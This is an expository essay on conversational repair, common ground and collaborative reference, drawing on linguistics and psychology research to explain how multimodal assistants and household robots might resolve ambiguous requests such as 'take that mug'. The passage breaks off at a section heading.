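# Conversational repair and grounding as a model for how multimodal assistants resolve ambiguous references

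## Reference, ambiguity and common ground

Multimodal assistants are AI systems that take in images, and often sound, as well as text. Some answer questions about camera images, and some move a robot's arms. People talk to them about things in view much as they talk to each other, often in words that fit more than one of those things. *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two mugs stand side by side on a living-room table and a person tells a household robot to "take that mug". The robot can't tell from the words and the picture which mug the person means.

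Two people talking would hardly consider an ambiguous reference a problem. The listener asks "which one?", or picks up a mug and raises an eyebrow, and the speaker clarifies what they meant. Linguists call this repair, which means dealing with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding.

"That mug" is a referring expression, a word or phrase that a speaker uses to pick something out. Descriptions ("the blue mug"), names, demonstratives ("that one") and pronouns can all be referring expressions. The referent is the thing the speaker means. The candidate set is everything in view or in the conversation that fits the expression, which here includes both mugs. Referential ambiguity occurs when the expression, combined with the listener's context, fits more than one possible referent.

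### When a request is ambiguous

Cecchinato and colleagues turn this into a formal test. Take an image *I* from the robot's camera and an instruction *u*. Draw a box around each object that might be the target, and call the collection of boxes B(*I*). For each box *b*, let φ(*u*, *I*, *b*) equal 1 if the thing in the box satisfies the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The boxes that pass form the set

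R(*u*, *I*) = { *b* ∈ B(*I*) : φ(*u*, *I*, *b*) = 1 }

and the request is ambiguous when R has more than one member, unambiguous when it has exactly one. With two mugs on the table, R has two members.

The count doesn't depend on the speaker's intention. TheSpeaker wants one particular mug, but the test measures only whether the words and the picture are enough to identify it. The test also has no label for a request that nothing fits, such as "take that mug" in a room without mugs. And because it treats fit as yes or no, it counts a mug already in the speaker's hand as a match for "that mug", though few speakers would mean it.

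The test also leaves out earlier conversation, which Inadumi, Lee and Yoshino (2026) take into account in *Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding*. Their example is "Can you pass me the drink?", said in front of several drinks. They define the candidate set as the objects that remain plausible given the dialogue so far, and they count them again after each question and answer. The set usually shrinks, but it can grow when a later remark makes a new object plausible. People seem to agree fairly well about what belongs in it. When two annotators independently marked the same dialogues, their sets matched with an average score of about 0.94 where several objects remained plausible, on a scale where 1 means the sets are identical.

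The two counts can differ for the same request. If the person said "I'm finished with the striped one" just before "take that mug", the request is ambiguous by the first count but probably has one candidate left by the second. An assistant needs the second count to act, while the first shows whether the assistant needed any context beyond the words and the scene.

Cecchinato and colleagues sort ambiguous requests by the source of the ambiguity. Sometimes the wording is explicit, but several objects in the scene match it. "Pass me the mug" is ambiguous when there are several mugs, and "Pass me the white object" is ambiguous when there is both a white plate and a white bowl. In other cases, the wording itself doesn't describe the object. The pronoun in "Put it on the table", for example, may have no clear antecedent. A Japanese speaker can leave the object out and say only *totte*, "pass".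 Linguists call this zero anaphora. It is also common in Chinese and Korean, while English usually requires at least an "it".

The source of an ambiguity affects where the listener should look for help. If the object is missing or vague, it has often come up a moment earlier, and a listener who remembers it doesn't need to ask. If there are two similar mugs, earlier talk may contain nothing that tells them apart, so the listener has to find a difference, such as a chip or a position on the table, and ask the speaker to choose. "Take that mug" has both problems, because "that" depends on something outside the sentence and the scene contains two mugs it could refer to.

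### Two meanings of "grounding"

Research on assistants uses "grounding" in two senses, and it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about the other. In *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) reviewed decades of papers with the word in the title or abstract. They found that language processing researchers use it for almost any linking of text to data, images or sound. Cognitive scientists use it for the process by which two parties establish the shared information they need to communicate.

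Visual grounding is the computer-vision task of locating in an image the thing an expression describes, usually by drawing a box around it. Conversational grounding is the work of establishing that the listener has understood something well enough for the conversation to continue.

A robot with flawless visual grounding could draw perfect boxes around two mugs on a table and still be unable to tell from the image which one the person wants. *Conversational Grounding in LLMs* (Elizabeth, Lecorvé and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A user asks for the blue mug on the counter, and the system finds two. It asks whether the user means the striped one or the plain round one. The user answers "the round one", the system says "okay", and it then has to go back to the scene and work out which mug is round. The system alternates between linking words to objects and clarifying with the user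 what they mean, and a failure at either leaves the user with the wrong mug or none.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that two speakers can both have their words firmly linked to the world but linked differently, because they differ in what they perceive, what they know and how they categorize things. For example, one person may call something a mug that another calls a cup. Speakers therefore need some negotiation to agree on what their words refer to in a conversation, even when each speaker's words are well linked to the world.

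Chandu and colleagues make a related distinction between static and dynamic grounding. In static grounding, the system takes its data as the common ground from the start. When someone asks for the weather, for example, it looks up the answer and reads it out. In dynamic grounding, the system can ask or acknowledge before it answers, and the person clarifies or confirms, until they agree on what the request was. Most research in 2021 assumed static grounding. That assumption fails for the mugs because the data contain two matches and the static procedure has no step for finding out which one the person meant.

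### Common ground and the grounding criterion

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the standard account of grounding in conversation. It defines common ground as the mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions of the people talking. For example, when a man complains about "my dogs" and means his feet, the reference succeeds only if he and his listener both come to believe that he means his feet, and each thinks the other believes it.

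By this standard, much of what an assistant knows about its user is not common ground. Suppose the robot has logged that its owner nearly always drinks from the striped mug, and the owner doesn't know it keeps track. The log is useful evidence about which mug the owner means by "that mug", but the two have never established anything about it together. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines a later stage of the same problem, which is whether something the user and assistant did establish survives when the assistant compresses the conversation into stored memory and has to act on that memory in another session.

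Clark and Brennan explain how something enters common ground by dividing each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. On this account, Alan had not succeeded in asking the question when he first spoke it, because Barbara had not yet shown that she understood it.

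Before a listener accepts an utterance, she may be in any of four states: she hasn't noticed that the speaker said anything, she noticed but didn't hear it correctly, she heard the words but didn't understand what they meant, or she understood. Different parts of one utterance can leave her in different states. The robot at the table, for example, has understood "take" but has heard the words "that mug" without identifying the referent.

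Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence of understanding as well as signs of trouble. This evidence can be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh" or a nod, continued attention, or a next turn that makes sense as a reply. Some of it is stronger than the rest. A robot that says "okay" is signalling that it has understood, but it may have settled on the wrong mug. If it reaches for the mug on the left, the speaker can see at once which mug it settled on and whether that was right.

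Two people could go on confirming each other's confirmations forever, but they don't, partly because they settle for much less than certainty. Clark and Brennan call their standard the grounding criterion, which is met when speaker and listener mutually believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". What counts as sufficient depends on the purpose. In the British directory-enquiry calls they describe, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, because one wrong digit would have made the call pointless, whereas people don't repeat gossip back this way. The two parties can also have different standards at the same time. For example, a father teaching a five-year-old a game may keep checking that the child understands long after the child is satisfied.

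The criterion distinguishes whether a request is ambiguous from whether anyone needs to resolve the ambiguity, which the formal test alone does not do. If both mugs are clean and the person only wants something to drink from, either will do, and the robot already understands the request well enough with two candidates. If the robot is clearing up and one mug holds somebody's half-finished tea, it doesn't yet understand the request well enough to act. R has two members in both cases, and the picture may be nearly the same. But to apply the criterion, an assistant needs some grasp of what the person is trying to do, and it often has to infer that too.

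### What the assistant sees and hears

A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and produces text, though recent ones accept other inputs too. *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* (2026), the documentation for a VLM meant for robots, lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and text as the only output. An embodied agent, which is a robot or simulated agent that perceives a scene and acts in it, also needs a way to turn that text into movement. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) described a Google DeepMind system in which the VLM talks with people, monitors the room and plans the steps, while a second model converts vision and language into motor control. A newer version of the second model followed on 10 November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented it as the company's most capable. In a system divided this way,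 the VLM is the natural place to catch an ambiguous reference such as "that mug", before the instruction reaches the model that moves the arm.

A robot in the same room as its user has many cues besides words, though each can mislead. Clark and Brennan point out that people talking face to face can hear each other's timing and intonation and see what the other is doing and looking at, so they can settle a reference by glancing or pointing.

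Pointing is the obvious way to show which of two mugs you mean, but it is less exact than it feels. In *MIGU*, Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026) built a robot system that combines pointing with language, and they note that the intended object may not lie on the line along which the person points. Their model puts the spread in a person's sense of a target's direction at 0.044 radians, or about two and a half degrees. At two metres, that is roughly nine centimetres to either side, about the width of a mug, and the camera's error in reading the hand adds to it.

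Combining the cues still helps a great deal. On 100 real scenes, their system found the right target 46% of the time without the pointing, 51% without the language and the visual context, and 83% with everything. In another 12 scenes, the right target was its second choice. This looks much like the two-mug problem, where the cues narrow the options to a couple of candidates but aren't enough to choose between them.

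Gaze has a different weakness. People look at the thing they are talking about, but they also look at a listener to check for attention, and at whatever happens to move. In speech, a speaker can stress a word, as in "*that* mug", or turn a description into a question with rising intonation. A system that first transcribes the speech, as Lu and colleagues' does, loses most of this information before the language model receives the text.

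The camera rarely has the same view as the user. The formal test counts the candidates in the robot's image. If a second mug is hidden behind the kettle from the robot's position, the count is one and the request is classified as unambiguous, although the person can see two mugs and may well mean the other one. A phone assistant has a narrower version of this problem, since its camera shows what the phone faces but not where the user is looking or pointing.

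The meaning of spatial phrases also depends on viewpoint. *AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "find the plant right of the sofa", where the sofa faces the observer. The observer's right is then the sofa's left, so the phrase refers to a different plant depending on whose right the speaker means. Speakers usually don't specify this and rely on context or convention to make it clear. Vision-language models tend to default to the observer's viewpoint, which for a robot is the camera's. *LeRF* (2026) reports that even the leading models have trouble distinguishing a requested viewpoint from the camera's.

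When a robot faces its user across a table, a repair can seem to succeed but still fail because their left and right are reversed. For example, the robot asks which mug the person wants, the person says "the left one", and the robot takes the mug on its own left, which is on the person's right.

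## How people repair trouble in conversation

If the robot takes the mug on the wrong side, the person across the table will probably say something like "no, my left". People deal with much of the trouble in conversation in a turn or two like this, and they do it in an order regular enough for researchers to map. Conversation analysts, who are sociologists and linguists, record ordinary talk and transcribe it closely, timing silences to a tenth of a second. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) gave the field its basic description of repair.

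Schegloff and colleagues preferred "repair" to "correction" because much of what they found on their tapes involved no mistake. One speaker, for example, broke off a story to search for the name of a girl from school, and then remembered it. By contrast, an Avon saleswoman made an obvious grammatical slip while describing two perfumes, and neither she nor her customer took any notice. They concluded that any part of an utterance can become a trouble source, meaning the part that causes the problem, once somebody treats it as one. The phrase "that mug" contains no error, but a listener may treat it as a trouble source if there is more than one mug in the room.

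### The parts of a repair

Someone has to initiate a repair by showing that there is a problem, and someone has to supply a solution. Schegloff and colleagues separate these steps because different people can take them. A speaker can do both at once ("take that mug, I mean the blue one"). A speaker can also start a repair that the listener finishes, as when someone in one recorded conversation couldn't think of Mr Watts's first name and the other person supplied "Dan". When the listener asks "which one?" and the speaker answers "the blue one", conversation analysts call it other-initiated repair because the listener started it. Less often, the listener takes both steps by correcting the speaker.

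An attempt at repair can also fail. In one recording, Roger asked the others what they thought. After two seconds of silence, someone said "hm?", and Roger told them to forget it.

The chances to start a repair come in a fixed order. The speaker can start one while still talking or just after finishing. The listener can then start one in the next turn. If the listener responds without doing so, the speaker can start one after hearing the response. Nearly all the repairs that Schegloff and colleagues describe begin somewhere in those three turns.

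In second-position repair, the listener starts the repair in the turn right after the trouble source. For example, a person tells a robot, "take that mug". The robot delays the request to ask, "which one?", and the person answers, "the blue one". The robot then carries out the request by taking the blue mug.

*Other-initiated repair across languages* (Dingemanse and Enfield, 2015) includes an almost identical exchange from a Siwu-speaking family in Ghana. A mother asked her son Sesi to take "the thingy" for her. He said "what", she told him to take the small pot and bring it to her, and he did. She repeated the request in case he hadn't heard it, and named the pot in case he had heard but didn't know what she meant.

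### Why speakers usually correct themselves

Speakers fix their own talk far more often than other people fix it for them. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction. By "preference" they are describing how people take turns in a way that keeps giving the speaker the next chance to fix the problem, not what people like or want.

Speakers get the first chances to fix a problem in what they say. Listeners rarely interrupt to start a repair, and they often leave a short gap after the speaker finishes, which gives the speaker another chance to catch the problem unprompted. In one recording, a boy playing water tag counted "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Another child, Susan, waited until he reached ten before saying "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?"

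Even then she only questioned the number and left him to find the right one. Adults also leave the correction to the speaker when they plainly know the answer. When Ken called someone a waiter, Al said "wait-er?", Ken said "waitress, sorry", and Al told him that was better.

Listeners who do correct a speaker usually soften it with an "I think", a joke or a "you mean...?". Schegloff and colleagues explain that a listener who understands well enough to correct the speaker could carry on instead, so a flat correction delays the conversation, and speakers often hear it as disagreement. One apparent exception is that adults seem to correct children more freely, and people may do the same with learners of any age, though Schegloff and colleagues based this more on casual observation than on their tapes.

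Al could have said "waitress" himself, but with the two mugs, only the speaker knows which one they meant by "that mug". This gives the listener a simpler reason to leave the solution to the speaker, since the listener can at most suggest a mug and wait for a yes or no.

### Repair after a wrong response

Sometimes the listener misunderstands without noticing and goes ahead. For example, a person says "take that mug", the robot picks up the striped one, and the person says "no, I mean the blue one". This is third-position repair, in which a speaker corrects a misunderstanding revealed by the listener's response. The request is in first position, the response in second and the correction in third.

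Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, worked out how such corrections arise and what they consist of. Since a response shows how the listener took the words, a speaker who gets a wrong one can often tell what the listener misunderstood. Schegloff found that speakers build the correction from up to four parts, in a nearly constant order:

- an opening, usually "no";
- an acceptance such as "that's okay", if the listener has heard a complaint and apologized or made excuses;
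- a rejection of the misunderstanding, such as "I don't mean the striped one";
- the repair itself, which usually starts with "I mean".

Speakers can leave out any of these, and the acceptance is the one they leave out most.

The two most common misunderstandings in Schegloff's material were mistaking what the speaker was referring to and mistaking what the speaker was trying to do, such as hearing a complaint in a remark that wasn't intended as one. In one case of wrong reference, a press officer named Annie asked the chief engineer at a civil defence headquarters which ones were closed and which were open. He began pointing and saying "This, this, this". She told him she meant the roads, not the shelters. "Ones" could refer to either, and his pointing showed her which he had in mind. He said "oh", paused for eight seconds and started again, this time with a street name. Schegloff considers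 this second attempt the main purpose of third-position repair, in which the speaker in effect asks again and the listener can give a different response.

A speaker can repair a misunderstanding only if they can see what it was. A man with a suspended driving licence rang a radio phone-in and mentioned that he worked in a driving school. The host apparently took him for an instructor and asked what he did there. The caller wasn't an instructor and didn't see the assumption behind the question, so he said "excuse me?" and then asked what the host meant. The confusion became clear only after several more turns.

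An "I mean" in the third turn doesn't always follow a misunderstanding. In *Third Turn Repair*, Schegloff describes speakers who correct their own slip a moment late. One woman said that a man was going to make his own paintings, heard "mm hm", and then said she meant his own frames. The listener had given no sign of misunderstanding her. An assistant would have to change its plan in either case, but only a third-position repair is evidence that it misread the speaker.

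Listeners can also discover the mistake themselves, one step later, in what Schegloff calls fourth-position repair. A civil defence director rang the home of a truck-yard manager called Phil and greeted him by name. The manager's son, also called Phil, had answered the phone and thought the greeting was for him. When the caller went on to ask about requests for trucks, the boy realised which Phil the caller wanted and said "Oh you want my daddy".

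Schegloff found only a handful of fourth-position repairs, because people catch most trouble earlier. After the fourth position, conversation has no regular place for repair. Ekberg's *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* examines a rare exception, in which someone explained the problem after the exchange containing it had ended.

### Three ways to signal a problem

In other-initiated repair, the form of the listener's signal affects what the speaker does next. Schegloff and colleagues listed several English forms and ranked them by how precisely they locate the trouble, from "huh?" (least precise) to "you mean...?" (most precise). Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, group such forms into three types, which they found in every language they examined.

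A listener who makes an open request, such as "huh?" or "sorry?", signals a problem without indicating where it is. Speakers usually respond by repeating themselves. At the table, the speaker would say "take that mug" again, which would help a robot that missed the words but not one that heard them and sees two mugs.

In a restricted request, the listener asks the speaker to repeat or specify the part that caused the problem. "Which one?" is a restricted request, and "the blue one" is a full answer to it. The question also shows that the listener understood the rest. A robot that asks "Which one?" shows that it has recognized the request to take something.

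With a restricted offer, the listener proposes a solution and asks the speaker to confirm it. For example, the robot asks "the blue one?", and if the guess is right, the person only has to say "yeah". If it is wrong, the person usually has to add a correction, although "no" is enough to identify the other mug when there are only two.

English speakers can turn the same word into different requests by changing its pitch. Kendrick (2015), in *Other-initiated repair in English*, collected 227 repairs from 411 minutes of video. "What?" with rising pitch was an open request. "What" with falling pitch showed that the listener had heard a word such as "it" or "that one" but couldn't tell what it referred to. When James asked his housemates whether they had heard of "that one", Kerry said "what" with falling pitch, and he told her it was a documentary about Bono instead of repeating the question.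 Similarly, "who" with rising pitch means that the listener missed or didn't recognize a name, and "who" with falling pitch means that the listener doesn't know who "he" is. An assistant that speaks its questions aloud would need to use the right pitch, since a user who hears a rising "what?" may just say "take that mug" again.

The speaker's answer can itself be unclear. James also asked his housemates when they would be ready. They asked what for, and he said "to do the boost". Kerry asked "What boost", and he said "out the room". Another housemate asked what room, and James said "leave" only after two more questions. He seems to have been obscure on purpose, but speakers can also be unclear by accident. For example, "the one by the kettle" is a clear answer only if the robot can see the kettle and knows which side of it counts as "by".

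### Repair in twelve languages

Most of the early research was on English, so the repair system it described might have been specific to English speakers. Dingemanse and colleagues tested this on video of informal conversation in 12 languages from eight families, including Mandarin, Lao, Siwu and Argentine Sign Language. They took ten-minute segments from as many conversations as they could, about four hours per language, and searched them for every case of other-initiated repair.

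The study found 2,053 repairs in 48.5 hours of conversation, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Ninety-five percent began within about four minutes of the previous one. The three types accounted for 92% of cases on average, and most of the rest combined them. Nearly half of the listeners' signals of trouble repeated some of the speaker's words, as "which mug?" does.

The researchers then asked what determines the type a listener uses. "Huh?" is the easiest thing to say and leaves the speaker with most of the work, so a listener who cared only about saving effort would say it every time. Dingemanse and colleagues argue that people instead choose the most specific form they can manage. Their main evidence is how the choice changes with the conditions:

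| Conditions when the trouble arose | Estimated chance of an open request |
|---|---|
| No noise, overlapping talk or distraction | 39% |
| Noise | 78% |
| Two people talking at once | 76% |
| Listener busy with something else | 76% |

People ask less specific questions when they have probably heard less. If the utterance that caused the trouble was the answer to a question, which a listener can partly anticipate, the chance of an open request such as "huh?" fell to 9%. Listeners also became more specific when a first attempt didn't resolve the problem. After an initial "huh?", the chance that the next attempt would be another open request was only about 17%.

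The same thing happens in the earlier English tapes. Schegloff and colleagues quote a listener who started to repeat a word, "til-", then broke off and offered a full interpretation, "you mean like a week from tomorrow". Another listener, trying to find out where someone's cousin taught, said "where", then "Columbia?", then "you mean Manhattan?".

The evidence that listeners use "the most specific form they can manage" is still indirect, because nobody can observe the question a listener could have asked but didn't. Dingemanse and colleagues infer it from the circumstances. Also, 39% is a high share of open requests for people who could hear well and had nothing else to attend to. Some may have been thinking about something else, which wouldn't show on video.

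The researchers also measured how much effort a repair takes, using the number of written characters in each turn as a proxy. They compared the length of the original utterance with the combined length of the listener's signal and the speaker's solution. Since a repair takes two turns and the original took one, a ratio of about 1 to 2 would be unsurprising, and a simulation with randomly chosen utterances gave 1 to 1.7. In the real conversations, the estimated ratio was 1.2 to 1, so on average the whole repair was no longer than the utterance it fixed, and if anything slightly shorter. People keep repairs short by not repeating what the listener already understood.

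The two parties share this cost differently depending on the type. "Take that mug" is 13 characters long, counting spaces, and the possible repairs divide up as follows:

| Listener's signal | Speaker's solution | Total characters | Listener's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| huh | take that mug | 16 | 19% |
| which one | the blue one | 21 | 43% |
| the blue one | yeah | 16 | 75% |

The listener's signals in this invented example are close in length to the averages in the recordings, which were 3.7 characters for an open request, 10.4 for a restricted request and 13.0 for a restricted offer. The listener's share of the work rose in the same order in all 12 languages. Dingemanse and colleagues interpret this as altruism, because the listener takes on work that the speaker would have to do if the listener only said "huh?" Self-interest may also explain some of it, since a listener who asks "which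 one?" is more likely to get a useful answer the first time.

The mug example is far from the average, because the request is so short that all three repairs are longer than it. People may well give a household robot many commands of about this length, in which case its questions will often be longer than the commands. Character counts also leave out the silence while the listener works out what to ask, which could matter a good deal with a slow assistant.

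### Misunderstandings that nobody repairs

The people in these recordings were relatives, friends, neighbours and acquaintances, talking in familiar places. Dingemanse and Enfield note that nobody had given them instructions or a task. The speakers shared much common ground that a new assistant and its user don't have. Repair can look different in other settings. Schegloff limits his account to ordinary conversation and cites research that found no third-position repair in job interviews. People who build something from another person's instructions often act on a guess instead of asking.

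The rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes also doesn't measure how often references are ambiguous, because it covers trouble of every kind, including words the listener didn't hear. And the researchers counted a question as a repair only if the original speaker treated it as one. If someone asked "which one?" and the speaker kept talking without responding, the case was excluded, so the figures can't show how often such questions go unanswered.

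Above all, the count includes only repairs that somebody began, and people sometimes notice a misunderstanding and let it pass. Schegloff describes a phone call in which a woman asked her sister whether the sister's husband hadn't gone golfing after all. The sister thought the question was about herself and complained that she wouldn't be able to go out in a boat for a long time. The woman said "awww" and then asked about the husband again, by name, as if for the first time. She got her answer without pointing out the mistake.

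In other cases neither person notices the misunderstanding. In experiments where pairs of people match abstract shapes called tangrams, researchers know which shape the speaker meant, so they can count the errors that both partners miss. With recordings of everyday talk, they rarely have anything to check against. Schegloff found one exception in a radio phone-in from the Vietnam War. The host and a caller had been discussing both Vietnam and Korea, and both kept saying "there". The caller said that American troops were there for the United Nations, meaning Korea. The host thought he meant Vietnam, called the claim a "cockeyed idea" and told him to check his facts, and by the end they were almost shouting.

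The caller checked and rang back the same evening with a page number from the *World Almanac*. The two discovered only then that they had been arguing about different countries, and the host apologized. If the caller hadn't rung back, the recording would have contained only a quarrel about the United Nations, and a count of repairs would have missed the misunderstanding over "there".

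## How people settle a reference together

In the radio quarrel over "there", the host and the caller each assumed the other knew which country he meant. Traditional accounts of reference rest on much the same assumption. The speaker finds the right words, and the listener works out what they stand for. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, cite the philosopher John Searle's 1969 version, in which a speaker refers to a dog by using an expression intended to identify it for the listener.

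Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, called this the literary model, because the speaker in it behaves like someone writing for distant readers. They found four assumptions in it:

- the speaker uses a name, a description or a pronoun;
- the speaker intends that phrase, together with common ground, to be enough to identify the referent;
- the speaker has nothing more to do after saying it;
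- the speaker alone controls how the reference goes.

All four fail in ordinary talk. Speakers have little time to plan, listeners have to follow the words as they are spoken, and a listener who is present can nod, frown or interrupt while the speaker is still choosing what to say.

The literary model can't account for phrases that only work if the listener responds. In a trial phrase, the speaker ends with rising pitch to ask whether the listener has recognized the referent. In a recording of one person telling another how to assemble a water pump, the instructor said "the small blue cap we talked about before?" and waited for a "yeah" before explaining what to do with it. In an installment phrase, the speaker gives a description in pieces and waits for a sign of understanding after each. The same instructor said "the hole on the side of that tube", got another "yeah", and only then added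 that it was the one nearest the top.

Speakers also start with phrases they know are inadequate. They say "what's-his-name" while they search for the name, or they stall and let the listener finish, as when one person said "that tree has, uh, uh" and the other supplied "tentworms".

### The tangram experiment

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs studied such exchanges from start to finish by having pairs of students talk about figures that have no ready names. The two students sat on either side of an opaque screen, each with an identical set of 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, a black figure made by arranging seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had to rearrange a shuffled set to match. They could talk as much as they liked. The experimenters then shuffled both sets and the pair started again, for six trials in all. The eight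 pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

In the simplest exchange, a director said that number 4 was "the guy leaning against the tree", and the matcher said "okay". She was telling him that she had found the figure and put it in place. She was also accepting his way of seeing it, since she could have objected that the figure looked nothing like a man or a tree.

If the first phrase, *x*, wasn't good enough, one of the partners changed it in one of three ways:

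- **Repair** produced a corrected phrase, *x*′. One director put a figure's legs to the left and then said "I mean, to the right".
- **Expansion** added a further description, *y*, so that the pair ended up with *x* + *y*. When a director said "the rabbit" and the matcher answered only "uh", he added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. Matchers could also supply the extra detail themselves, as when one heard about a man reading a book and asked "kind of standing up?"
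- **Replacement** discarded *x* for a different phrase, *z*. One director described a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked, "The guy that's pointing to the left again?" The director said "that's it!" and used her description on the next trial.

The partners then judged the new version in the same way and revised it again if necessary. A matcher who wasn't sure could delay her verdict with a doubtful "okay". The director had to be satisfied too. After one matcher said "okay", the director still asked "You've got that one, right?", perhaps because "okay" can mean either "I follow you so far" or "I've placed it".

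The same steps would apply if a person told a robot, "Take that mug." The robot would request an expansion by asking "which one?", the person would add "the one with the chip", and they would settle on "that mug, the one with the chip".

Pairs needed less of this as they went on. The table gives the percentage of figure placements in which each kind of exchange occurred.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
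|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director's phrase, then "okay" | 18 | 55 | 75 | 80 | 88 | 84 |
| Matcher asks for more description | 36 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Matcher adds a detail and asks if it is right | 37 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Matcher offers a replacement | 10 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Partners check again after an acceptance | 35 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the last, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Most of the fall came between the first and second trials.

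One director's descriptions of a figure show how the wording changed across trials. On the first trial, the director said that it looked like "a person who's ice skating", with two arms stuck out in front. On the second, the director called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?" in a questioning tone. That tone was gone by the third trial, and from the fourth on, the figure was "the ice skater". This director was unusual in taking only one turn each time, as most pairs went back and forth, but the move from "a person" to "the person" is typical. Directors always began by describing a figure, and they referred to it as something already known only when they and their partners shared a way of seeing it.

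Other pairs saw the same figure as a ballerina, or as a person with a leg sticking out behind. One pair never agreed about another figure, and one partner ended up calling it "your monk and my machine-gun".

Household objects are easier to refer to than tangrams because they have familiar names. In a pilot with pictures of six common animals, many directors simply said "the zebra" or "the bear" the first time. But the name "mug" doesn't help when there are two mugs, and people have no standard term for the one with the slightly thinner handle. Agreeing on a description is then nearly as hard as it is with tangrams.

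The experiment also provides less evidence about trial and installment phrases than one might expect from the theory. Directors almost never used installments after the first trial, and they often raised their pitch just because they were going through a list, so Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs couldn't tell which phrases were trial phrases. The evidence for both comes mainly from recordings of other conversations.

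### Least collaborative effort

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed that speaker and listener try to minimize the total work they do between them, from the first word until both accept the reference. They called this the principle of least collaborative effort. Earlier theories held instead that speakers look for the shortest phrase that will identify the referent.

A speaker could usually avoid questions by putting more work into the first phrase. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs give three reasons why speakers often don't. They may not have time to compose a better phrase, the full description may be too complicated to take in at once, or they may not know what the listener will understand and can find out fastest by trying a phrase. Someone asking a robot for a mug could work out which mugs it can see and which differences it can make out, then describe the right one perfectly, but saying "that mug"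 and answering one question may well be less work for both.

The principle also applies to listeners, who should say as precisely as they can what information is missing. Matchers asked "Putting a shoe on?" when they could have said "what?" This fits the later finding by Dingemanse and colleagues that people ask the most specific question they can.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested their account against one based on information alone. Fewer figures remain as a trial goes on, so a director needs fewer words to single one out, and on the information account descriptions should shorten equally on every trial. On the first trial, directors used about 4.6 fewer words with each position they filled. On the last, the drop was only 0.4 words per position, which suggests that by then they were using agreed names and no longer tailoring each description to the remaining figures. However, descriptions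 on the last trial averaged only eight words and couldn't have shrunk by 4.6 words at each step, so the comparison is less decisive than it looks.

A more general difficulty is that the experiment measured effort only by counting words and turns. If a pair talks a lot, one can always suppose that talking less would have taken more thought.

### A larger replication

Eight pairs of Stanford students is a small sample. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) repeated the task online with the same 12 figures and analysed 83 pairs, who typed to each other in a chat box. In this simpler version, the director saw one figure highlighted and described it, the matcher clicked on a figure, and both immediately learned whether the choice was right. Each figure came up once in each of six rounds.

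The main result held up, with descriptions again becoming much shorter. The same happened in a separate set of 56 pairs who followed a procedure closer to the original. The share of matchers who sent at least one message also fell, from 75% in the first round to 4% in the last.

In the first round, online matchers chose wrongly about 23% of the time when they said nothing and 20% when they wrote something, even though Hawkins and colleagues had excluded pairs who seemed to be guessing or rushing. Matchers probably asked about the harder figures, so the small difference doesn't show that asking is useless. The original pairs got only 2% wrong over all six trials. They were talking aloud, they could go back and move a card, and they had to agree that they were finished before anyone checked. The online matchers could ask questions too, but they could also click as soon as one message arrived,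 and many evidently did so before they had understood.

The larger sample also made it possible to test why descriptions shorten. Directors shortened a description more when the matcher had chosen that figure correctly the last time than when the matcher had got it wrong, so practice alone doesn't explain the shortening. The effect was specific to the figure, and an error didn't make directors wordier about the next one. The computer supplied the evidence of success, so the finding shows that speakers respond to signs of understanding even when these don't come from anything the listener says.

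As directors shortened their descriptions, they tended to drop whole phrases at once and keep words they had used for only one figure. "Person" was of little use because it could describe half the tangrams. One director who began with a person raising their arms "like a choir singer" ended with "choir singer". Descriptions also diverged between pairs, so a figure that most people had first described in similar terms became "ghost" for one pair and "angel" for another.

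### Names that belong to a pair

Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called this kind of agreement a conceptual pact in 1996. The two people agree on a way of thinking about the object as well as a label for it. According to Galati and Brennan (2010), the partners drop hedges such as "sort of" and adopt each other's terms, and by using the same term, each signals that they have the same thing in mind.

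Hawkins and colleagues pick out two properties of these names from earlier experiments. The names are sticky, meaning that partners keep using them even after the surroundings change, as Brennan and Clark found. Suppose a couple have two blue mugs and call one of them "the chipped blue mug". If the other one breaks, "the blue mug" would be enough, but they will tend to keep mentioning the chip. The names are also specific to the partner. When a new matcher takes over, the director can't assume they will understand "the ice skater" and goes back to a fuller description.

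Stickiness causes a problem for the literary model and for any listener who reasons from it. A listener who assumes that speakers say only what they need to would infer from "the chipped blue mug" that there must be another blue mug, when the speaker may only be using a description agreed on earlier.

### Listeners who can't take part

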